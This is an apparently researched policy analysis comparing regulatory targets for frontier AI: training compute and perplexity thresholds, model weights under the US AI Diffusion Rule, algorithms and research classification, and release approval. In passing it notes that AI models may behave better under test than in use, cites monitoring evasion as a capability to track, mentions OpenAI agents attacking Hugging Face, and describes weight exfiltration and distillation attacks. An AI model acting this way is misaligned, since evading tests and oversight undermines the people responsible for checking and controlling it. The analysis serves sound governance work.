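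A law whose only trigger was a threshold of 10^26 would have missed most of that year's models from one of the leading developers, in large part because algorithms had improved. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may have caught many of them, but this is uncertain because "considerably less" than 10^26 could mean anything from half of it to a small fraction.

Kaplan added that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. The forecasts by Kumar and Manning and by Epoch AI both rest on a database of such estimates. Epoch AI's middle forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 may therefore be too high, and even a count from that database could include models that never reached the threshold.

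Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold, but that would bring in more of the startups Sacks is worried about. Heim and Koessler foresaw this conflict. More efficient training is a reason to lower a threshold, because a dangerous model then takes less compute to train, but also a reason to raise it, because smaller companies can then afford to cross it.

### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring what a training run achieves instead of how much compute it uses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards.

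Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower scores are better. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability were always one half, the perplexity would be 2, and its natural logarithm, the log-perplexity, would be about 0.69. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss, because they measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

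Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would need to reach a concrete milestone before going further, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Pachocki expects new and unpredictable abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

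A perplexity limit would solve one problem with compute thresholds. If a better algorithm produces the same model with a tenth of the compute, the model's perplexity stays the same, so the limit still applies. For this reason, a staff member at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, thought a perplexity limit would be much better than using compute alone.

OpenAI's figures also suggest that such a limit would matter soon. The company published scores for 13 models on material from its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would have taken about eleven months to pass through a range as narrow as 0.68 to 0.7 at the earlier rate, and would take about seven weeks at the later one. The philosopher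 Toby Ord suspects that the change comes partly from how OpenAI measured it, and the company acknowledges that its test set is small.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but replied that a limit on loss ignores reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

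Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the limit by training a model in ways that worsen its loss without making it weaker. If the limit covered only pre-training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that developers could also use the delay to find better training methods.

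Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies, because each divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 910. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their averages are 0.91 and 0.70, and the second company's model looks much closer to the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are. Scoring each model per word or per character would correct for this, but the companies would still need to test on the same text.

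Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider scheme but prefer other ways of slowing development. Kaplan suggests tracking three things alongside loss: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These would catch the gains from reinforcement learning. But all three require testing a trained model, so they cannot replace compute for deciding, before training starts, whether the law applies.

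### What would it cost to check?

A developer can calculate a run's compute with little effort, either with the formula above or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 5,000 A100s more than ten weeks. Real runs take longer because chips never work at full speed all the time.

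A regulator could check a figure like this against a cloud provider's records. If the developer owns its data centres, the regulator would have to inspect the developer's own records instead. Either set of records shows only how heavily the chips were used. The developer could have used the same chips over the ten weeks for one large run, for hundreds of small experiments or to answer customers' questions. To tell these apart, the regulator needs staff who can read training logs and trace which earlier models supplied weights or data. Most of the work of verification is therefore deciding which compute belongs to which model.

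Like REACH's tonnage bands, training compute is a proxy for risk that a company can easily calculate itself. But REACH requires more data at each of four tonnage levels, while the AI Act has a single compute threshold for systemic risk.

A regulator could limit the cost by checking only developers whose reported totals fall just below the threshold, along with a random sample of the rest. This works if the regulator knows who is training large models. Some proposals for international agreements are based on the assumption that it would, because governments would monitor every computing cluster big enough to train a dangerous model. As backslashN points out, Kaplan's figures weaken that assumption. If developers can train frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, governments will have to monitor smaller clusters, and there are many more of them.

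## How well does regulating the weights work?

Regulating training runs depends on finding them, while a law on weights applies to the files a run produces, wherever the developer stores or sends them.

Of the four things a law could regulate, weights are the most like a chemical substance. Someone always has custody of them, and a thief or customer who obtains them gets most of the model's abilities. But a thief can copy weights without taking the original, which is impossible with a drum of solvent.

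The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced the first restrictions on exporting weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued it in January 2025.

### Why control the weights?

The bureau argues first that a thief would need the weights, because a model without trained weights produces meaningless output. The other parts, such as the network design and the supporting code, are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer. A hostile government would need thousands of advanced chips for several months to train its own weights, but it could copy someone else's with ordinary computers.

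The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a terrorist group that obtained the weights once could permanently keep all of the model's abilities.

A rule on weights can also avoid restricting most customers. The framework restricted where companies could store the weights, but it put no new limits on foreigners who used a model through an API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another. A hospital in Brazil could use an American model without a licence as long as the weights stayed in an approved place.

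For the same reason, such a rule covers only part of the risk. It deals with theft and, if the legislature wishes, publication, but it does little about customers who misuse a model that never leaves the developer's servers. Limits on who may hold the weights also wouldn't have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was entitled to hold the weights.

### When do two files count as the same model?

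Weights are easy to change. A developer can compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, a process called quantisation, and the smaller file behaves almost like the original. The developer can also fine-tune the model or merge it with another, for example by averaging their weights. Each of these steps produces a different file, so a law has to define which files still count as the regulated model.

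An exact-file rule would cover only files whose digital fingerprint matches the original's. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one digit of the file changes. A descent rule would cover any model made from the original's weights. A capability rule would cover any model that did well enough on chosen tests, whatever its origin.

Suppose a developer trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and other people then make three new models from it:

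| New model | Exact-file rule | Descent rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compressed copy | Escapes, because the file is different | Covered | Covered, if compression has cost it little ability |
| A version fine-tuned to remove the safeguards, with 0.1% more compute | Escapes | Covered | Covered, though general tests may miss the added danger |
| A distilled student with weights of its own | Escapes | Escapes, unless the law also traces training data | Covered, if it scores well enough |

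The exact-file rule takes little effort to apply and gives a definite answer, so it is useful for recognising a stolen copy. But it cannot define the scope of a law, because a thief could escape it by changing a single digit.

A descent rule stops that trick but covers every later descendant, however limited. Even a model cut down until it could only read X-rays would still count as a descendant of a frontier model. A merged model has two or more parents, so the law would also need to set the minimum share a parent must contribute for the merged model to count as its descendant. REACH sets a minimum of 2% by weight for the building blocks of polymers, but nobody knows how a share of a model's weights translates into a share of its abilities.

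Of the three rules, the capability rule tracks the risk most closely, and it is the only one that catches the distilled student without further evidence. It is also the most expensive, because someone has to test every candidate model. The results depend on which tests the regulator chooses and how much inference compute it uses for them. A model could score poorly overall and still be dangerous in one field, such as virology.

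### The AI Diffusion Rule

The framework required a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The bureau would normally approve exports to 18 allies, such as Japan and Germany, and normally refuse them elsewhere. Companies based in the United States or those allied countries could store weights in most other places without a licence if the data centre met strict security conditions. This exception did not cover Macau or countries under an arms embargo, such as China. The licence requirement also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips subject to US controls.

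The Bureau of Industry and Security set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weaker models were already on computers around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Kaplan's later disclosure weakens the case for that threshold, because the control would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.

The framework mostly regulated modified models according to the model they descended from. Later training added to a closed model's total operations, so the fine-tuned version in the example would have had a total of 2.002 × 10^26 and still needed a licence. The rule also stated that foreign models remained subject to controls after fine-tuning or quantisation.

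A company that started from an open-weight model had more freedom. It could add its own training and keep the result secret without a licence, up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The percentage limit was the higher one if matching that model took more than 10^26 operations. If it took 4 × 10^26, for example, a company could add up to 10^26. The bureau's explanation of the rule gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25 instead, which would have mattered to any company whose added training fell between the two figures.

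The framework was also meant to cover distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the compute that produced the data and, if the other model was closed, the compute that trained it. Suppose training a student model takes 10^25 operations, and 30% of them use unpublished answers from a closed teacher model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The student's total rises to at least 2.1 × 10^26, so it needs a licence even though its own training is a tenth of the threshold. If only 8% of the training had used the teacher's answers, the total would have stayed at 10^25. The developer could also have avoided counting the extra compute by publishing the answers first.

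The control also excluded any closed model trained with less compute than someone would need, using the best published methods, to match the best open model. The bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download. This kept the rule focused on the frontier, but it let any developer in any country narrow the control by publishing a stronger open model.

Companies could use government guidance to judge for themselves whether they qualified for this exclusion, or they could ask the bureau. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggested that companies could find the comparison very difficult.

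### A rule in force that nobody enforces

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the bureau calling its own rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". The control on weights was therefore never tested in practice, so the evidence about it comes from its design.

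A year later, GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) found no sign that the department had taken any of the steps needed to rescind or replace the framework, which remained legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the blanket refusal to enforce the framework was itself a rule that the department was legally required to submit to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the framework, because the government has five years to bring a case and could change its policy.

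By then nothing comparable had replaced the control on weights. The department's May 2025 guidance was mainly about chips, such as how to spot buyers who might divert them to China. In June 2026 the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for a few weeks, but that action was against one company.

### Published weights

The framework's largest gap was its deliberate exemption of published weights. US export controls do not apply to published technology, so a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil could post them online for everyone without one.

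In July 2024 another part of the Commerce Department, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, had already reported on models with widely available weights. The government then chose to monitor the risks and consider action if they grew. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it considered the best ones weaker than the best closed models. The bureau decided that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

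The bureau listed the benefits that supporters of open models usually cite. Small research groups can study a model's safety, and defences against AI-assisted attacks, without a developer's permission. Governments and outside researchers can examine the risks for themselves. Small companies can build products that need expertise the leading developers lack, and the bureau noted that many of the best translation applications began this way. If all weights were closed, only the developers, their chosen partners and anyone who stole the weights would have access to them.

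In August 2026 the White House again placed no restrictions on open models. Its AI framework lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text, which the White House did not plan to publish, cannot be read as restricting open models after release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

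The research argument is strong for models behind the frontier, and a law could exempt those and restrict only the few that pose new dangers. The argument about competition is harder to answer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Customers now have a real alternative to closed models, and a ban on publishing frontier weights would take it away.

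However, an American ban could not take it away completely, because many of the best open models are Chinese. Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot, a Chinese developer that does not need the US government's goodwill. A rule that bound only American developers could leave the market for open models to their Chinese rivals. Seven Republican senators made a similar argument against the 2025 framework as a whole, warning that other countries would turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes.

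The US government could instead restrict the use of foreign models. According to Axios, the Trump administration has considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. It has also considered putting the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. These measures might keep Chinese models out of large companies' data centres, but they would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

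### How far behind are open models?

If a comparable model will soon be free to download, keeping a closed model's weights secure only delays access to similar capabilities. Estimates of the delay depend on how it is measured.

Epoch AI calculated in May 2026, using an index that combines many tests, that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The difference in scores was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months, so the gap was not clearly closing.

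A different index gave a similar result in June. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the leading closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. When closed models are improving quickly, an open model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable.

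The gap is wider on some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber abilities in October 2026, and at about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

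The cyber figure matters most for a law meant to prevent attacks. If a closed model has dangerous hacking skills, good security for its weights might give software companies about half a year to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals can download a similar model. That delay is useful, but lawmakers would have to ensure it was used for defence, because they could not count on keeping the ability scarce.

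### Distillation without theft

Some developers may be closing the gap by querying a model to copy its abilities, without obtaining its weights. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to extract Claude's abilities for their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account.

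Distillation did not require anyone to move Claude's weights. Anthropic complained instead that the companies had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. It also acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which leading developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that the line between such copying and standard industry practice is unclear. A law could therefore not ban distillation outright. It would have to distinguish cases by whose outputs a developer used and whether the developer had permission.

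Blocking accounts can make distillation harder, but may not prevent it. If Anthropic had stopped 99.9% of the 16 million exchanges, 16,000 would still have got through, and as few as 1,000 have sometimes been enough. Stopping most of them would still help, because exchanges differ in value and a developer needs far more of them to copy many abilities than to copy a single skill.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have done little about distillation, even if the government had enforced it. A student model would have avoided the extra count if Claude's answers made up 10% or less of its training, and any student model would have been exempt once its developer published the weights, as Moonshot does with its Kimi models. By August 2026, senior US officials were complaining more loudly about Chinese distillation, but the measures under discussion targeted companies and access rather than weights.

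### What would a regulator need to track weights?

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the legal text in an online archive of AI policies, sets out the framework's security conditions, which give an idea of the work involved. Data centres had to meet the requirements of FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. They also had to keep the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data, vet staff, run a programme to detect insider threats, and have either round-the-clock patrols or an intruder alarm with a 15-minute response.

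The most unusual condition limited how fast data could leave. The operator had to review every interface that could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, and cap each one's output at the rate its legitimate purpose required. If that rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API.

A model with one trillion weights, each stored as one byte, takes up one terabyte. To copy it in six months, a thief would need to take about 63 kilobytes a second, or half a megabit, which is much slower than an ordinary home internet connection. Compressing each weight to half a byte first would halve the required speed. Almost any useful connection would therefore fall under the stricter condition, and the protection depends on how well the operator has designed and secured the API.

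The framework's rules for recording who held the weights were less developed. Approved operators had to log how people used their systems and keep compliance records for five years. They also had to report twice a year on how many advanced chips they had bought, moved and lost, but they did not have to keep a similar inventory of copies of the weights. An inventory would need to record who made each copy, where it went and when it was deleted, including the partial copies that developers save during training. This is practical for closed models because there are only a handful of frontier developers, but it becomes impossible once a developer publishes the weights.

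The regulator would also need to trace where a suspicious model came from. A file fingerprint can identify an exact copy. If someone has compressed or lightly fine-tuned the model, an examiner could compare its weights with the original's, because most of them would still be close to their old values. That requires access to both sets of weights, and heavy retraining or merging would make a match harder to establish. A distilled student may share no weights with its teacher, so the examiner would have to look at the student's training data and the records of who had queried the teacher. If the student's developer is abroad, the examiner may be able to obtain only the query records.

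## Can an algorithm be the regulated object?

A company that learns a rival's training method can use it to train as many models as it can afford on its own chips, without stealing the rival's weights. Anyone else who learns the method can do the same and get a stronger model from the hardware they already own, so limits on chips or training compute restrict them less.

Algorithms are hard to control because they are ideas. Governments have tried to control ideas before, in nuclear physics and cryptography, with mixed results.

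### How much is a better method worth?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They used scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, and then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b covers everything else, mainly better methods and better data. To find k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama, because models in the same family share a recipe and differ in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so each year the compute needed for the same capability fell by a factor of:

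e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, training a model that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year. In two years it would take about 2.8 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If a government kept one year's progress from a rival, the rival would need six times as much compute to train the same model.

The true rate could be very different. Across the three Llama families, the estimates ranged from no gain to a 50-fold gain. A second calculation, which followed the models with the best methods of their time, gave a ninefold gain, with a range of 3- to 40-fold.

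| Assumed yearly gain | Compute after one year | Compute after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate) | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 50 times (highest estimate) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

Much of the uncertainty comes from k. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold gain and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they had too little data to test whether methods save as much at small scale as at large scale. Because b includes better data, a law that controlled only methods would leave part of the gain unregulated.

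A rule on algorithms could also cover a case that compute thresholds miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that uses a large, regulated model to discover a new architecture, then uses that architecture to train a powerful model with too little compute to fall under the law.

### Defining a method

If a law describes a dangerous training method precisely enough for a company to recognise what is forbidden, a foreign laboratory can read the same text and try the method. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that any attempt to set out the traits of dangerous algorithms in advance might give valuable secrets to adversaries, and they think these traits would be difficult to specify.

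A legislature could describe the effect instead, for example "any method that halves the compute needed to train a model". That wouldn't reveal how the method works, but a developer may not know how much compute a method saves until it has trained a large model with it. The definition would also cover much of the ordinary work of AI researchers, who are always looking for ways to save compute.

The US Atomic Energy Act avoids both problems by covering a whole subject. Information about how to make or use nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as someone thinks of it. This works tolerably well for bombs because few people outside weapons programmes need to know how to design them. The equivalent subject in AI would be how to train capable models, which universities teach and thousands of companies practise.

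Even with a good definition, a regulator would struggle to tell whether two methods are the same, because two teams can reach the same idea independently and write it in different code. Weights are easier to compare, since an examiner can check two sets number by number.

### China's algorithm filings

China requires algorithms with "public opinion characteristics" and "social mobilization capabilities" to be filed in a national algorithm registry. Rules from 2021 on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see, created the registry, and later rules on "deep synthesis", such as deepfakes, amended it (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The regulator published the first 30 filings in August 2022, including algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance (Carnegie Endowment, 2022).

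According to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a summary of a WIRED article, a company's filing must explain how its product avoids 31 categories of risk, including age and gender discrimination, psychological harm and "violating core socialist values". The company submits the filing to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which forwards it to the national office for final approval.

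The number of filings depends on what one counts. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* drew on more than 6,000 records up to November 2025, from a system with separate lists for recommendation-type algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* reports 487 entries in a single batch of deep synthesis filings in August 2024. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives an official total of 1,245 generative AI services as of 31 October 2026. Local offices had also registered 955 applications that use an already filed model, for example through an API. Eight months earlier, Digital Policy Alert had reported 796 services and 481 applications.

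In practice, the rules mostly regulate the service. The duty to register depends on whether a product can sway the public, and applications that share a model must each register separately. Live products must display the model's name and a filing number. The rules come closest to regulating the algorithm itself in deep synthesis, where companies that supply the technology to others must also file.

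In September and October 2026, the regulator recorded a change to the filing of only one of more than a thousand generative AI services. Developers surely changed far more models than that in those two months, so either most changes do not require a new entry or companies are not reporting them.

On 9 November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China shut down its separate algorithm filing system. Its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026) announced a single replacement for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain. The new system's name refers to "information services" that use new technologies.

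China therefore shows that a government can administer thousands of filings, but these filings are not meant to control powerful methods. A Chinese laboratory that found a way to train frontier models with a tenth of the compute would have no service to file until it launched a product to the public.

### Classifying AI research

The United States could instead treat some AI research as a state secret. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines a scheme modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which agencies could classify even research done by private companies.

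The best historical argument for secrecy comes from physicists who chose it themselves. Around 1940, a group reportedly led by Leo Szilard began to withhold papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Secrecy helped only because the Germans made a mistake that the paper would have corrected.

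A compulsory scheme would raise free speech problems under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, because engineers write them in readable code and discuss them with each other. They do not expect courts to protect weights, which are instructions to a machine. A rule on weights would therefore be easier to defend in court than a rule on training algorithms.

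US courts presume that an order forbidding publication, called a "prior restraint", is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a classified study. To win such a case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Publishing a training method would rarely meet that test, because someone would still have to obtain the chips, train a model and misuse it before anyone was harmed.

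The government has won once, at least for a time, when a federal court in 1979 barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, so no higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

Administrative law would also limit research classification. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great national importance, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law. The agency would then have to write detailed rules, and researchers might have moved on to other methods by the time it finished.

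Some controls on algorithms can still be lawful. US courts have often upheld limits on software when the government was concerned with what the software does rather than what its author wants to say. For example, they have allowed restrictions on code that helps people make untraceable guns. Companies that keep their methods secret have little reason to challenge limits on publishing them, so most lawsuits would probably come from universities and from developers who favour openness.

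### Cryptography in the 1990s

Regulators have more experience with cryptography, because the US government once regulated encryption programs as weapons. The Munitions List covered software that could keep information secret, and anyone exporting it needed a licence.

The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and published it as a paper and as source code, the human-readable form of a program. He sued the State Department, arguing that the licensing rules prevented academics from teaching the algorithm or presenting it at conferences. A district court ruled in 1996 that the code was speech. In 1999 an appeals court did not extend speech protection to object code, the version that a computer runs. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and Mark and Scher stress that it does not bind other courts.

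In a similar case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, but that judges should also consider what the code can do. The legal question therefore remains open, but the policy did not last. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, describes that decade's controls as a failure.

### The pause of 2026

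In 2026 the US government turned its attention to research that uses AI to break codes. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said in a joint statement (Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026) that they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They added that the public was in no immediate danger and that newer "post-quantum" standards were unaffected.

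The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked developers to pause such work. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. VandeHei compared the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime" and was unsure whether every company had complied. Reuters' sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had, and that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October.

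The NSA has also drafted rules for AI companies. The rules might require staff to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to make these decisions, because encryption is so important to national security. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about what they disclose but opposes slowing the research itself, because confidence in a code comes from repeated attempts to break it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard in the field.

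Secrecy is easier to justify for a flaw in encryption than for a training method. The flaw stops being useful to attackers once everyone has moved to the new standards, so a short delay in publishing it gives defenders time to switch. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. No similar switch would protect against a better training method, so the method would have to stay secret for as long as it remained useful.

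### How methods spread

Two companies independently found weaknesses in the same period. If only one had paused, the other could still have made its discovery. The secret held for months, by VandeHei's account, but the companies chose to report their findings and only a few people had to stay quiet.

Rivals can also work out a method once they know it exists. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and by July 2025 virtually every other frontier developer had replicated the approach, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Those developers knew where to look because they had seen that o1 worked, and OpenAI could hardly have sold the model without revealing that it did.

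A researcher who joins a competitor also brings knowledge of the methods that worked at the last company, and no inspector can search a person's memory. A law can require developers to guard their secrets, but that law regulates the developer rather than the algorithm.

A government's orders also apply only within its borders. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." This is a serious objection to any permanent ban, because one publication abroad would make the method available everywhere, but it is too strong if the aim is only a delay of some months.

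### Reviews, trials and lost work

A secrecy system needs reviewers who can recognise a dangerous result. The NSA has such reviewers for cryptography. Reviewers of training methods would have to predict how much compute an idea will save in a frontier model, perhaps from a small experiment. Even specialists cannot be sure that savings at one scale carry over to another.

Leaks are also hard to prosecute. Prosecutors may have to reveal classified information in court to prove that someone disclosed it, so officials often use internal discipline instead.

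The greatest harm is probably the lost research. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the gap in code-breaking is similar, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of it. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it. AI companies employ experts from all over the world, and the draft rules would require the companies to seek exemptions for foreign experts or give the work to Americans.

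### Recipes in chemical law

Chemical registration has no real counterpart to a rule on algorithms, because it covers substances and products, not the processes used to make them. A chemist who finds a cheaper way to make methanol has nothing new to register under REACH as long as the result is still methanol. Regulators consider the process only where it helps identify a product or its impurities, as with plant extracts and pesticides.

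REACH can work without regulating how chemicals are made because a cheaper process usually leads companies to sell more of a chemical, and they must then provide more safety data. But under a training-compute threshold, a better training method can reduce the compute needed for an equally capable model so far that the law no longer covers it.

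## How well does regulating deployments work?

Developers have to deploy a model to earn anything from it, however they train it. A rule on deployments applies at that point.

Regulating deployments can mean two different rules. Under release approval, a regulator decides whether a developer may give outsiders access to a model at all. Under use approval, a regulator decides whether a company may use AI for a particular purpose, such as driving a taxi or screening job applicants. American drug law relies mainly on release approval. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved a drug for sale, doctors may prescribe it for conditions the agency never reviewed. Pesticide law relies on use approval, because farmers are legally required to follow the label.

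### Approving a model before release

Release is the last point at which a single company controls who can use a model. Until then, the developer can fix a dangerous fault without any customer having encountered it. After release, hundreds of millions of people may be using the model, and hardly any of them could test it themselves.

A regulator that examines releases can also take safeguards into account. In June 2026 Anthropic offered its most powerful model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to selected organisations, while Fable 5, the version for general use, had the same underlying capabilities but more guardrails and safety filters (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). A rule on releases can let the public have Fable and reserve Mythos for vetted customers, whereas a rule on weights would probably have treated the two alike.

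Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine how well drug-style approval would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto, where the regulator uses the test results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The testing and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator can insist on good tests because it needs the results, and the company tests more because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they want to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge the next one. Frontier developers, which release new models every few months, would have the same incentive.

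But drug approval depends on conditions that AI mostly lacks. The FDA can identify the product, because a drug is a particular molecule. It usually knows which companies are developing drugs and when they are running trials. It also knows which harms to look for. Researchers have measured liver damage from drugs for decades, for example, and can estimate how often a new drug will cause it.

An AI product is much harder to define. Suppose a regulator approves a chatbot in March. In April the developer loosens a content filter, in May it connects the chatbot to a web browser, and in June it allows ten times more inference compute for each question. The weights stay the same throughout. If the approved product is the set of weights, the developer needs no new approval for these changes, but if it is the whole system, the developer needs one for each change.

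The definition also affects what a regulator can learn after approval. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all take the same molecule. But if thousands of companies each adapt a model in their own way, a regulator may learn little from an accident at one about the risk at the others.

Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk may be an even greater obstacle. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors' stress tests of financial institutions did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model may also behave better during a test than in normal use.

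Approval can also come too late. A drug that fails its trials usually does no harm in storage, but someone can steal an unreleased model. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need permission for some earlier steps, such as a large training run.

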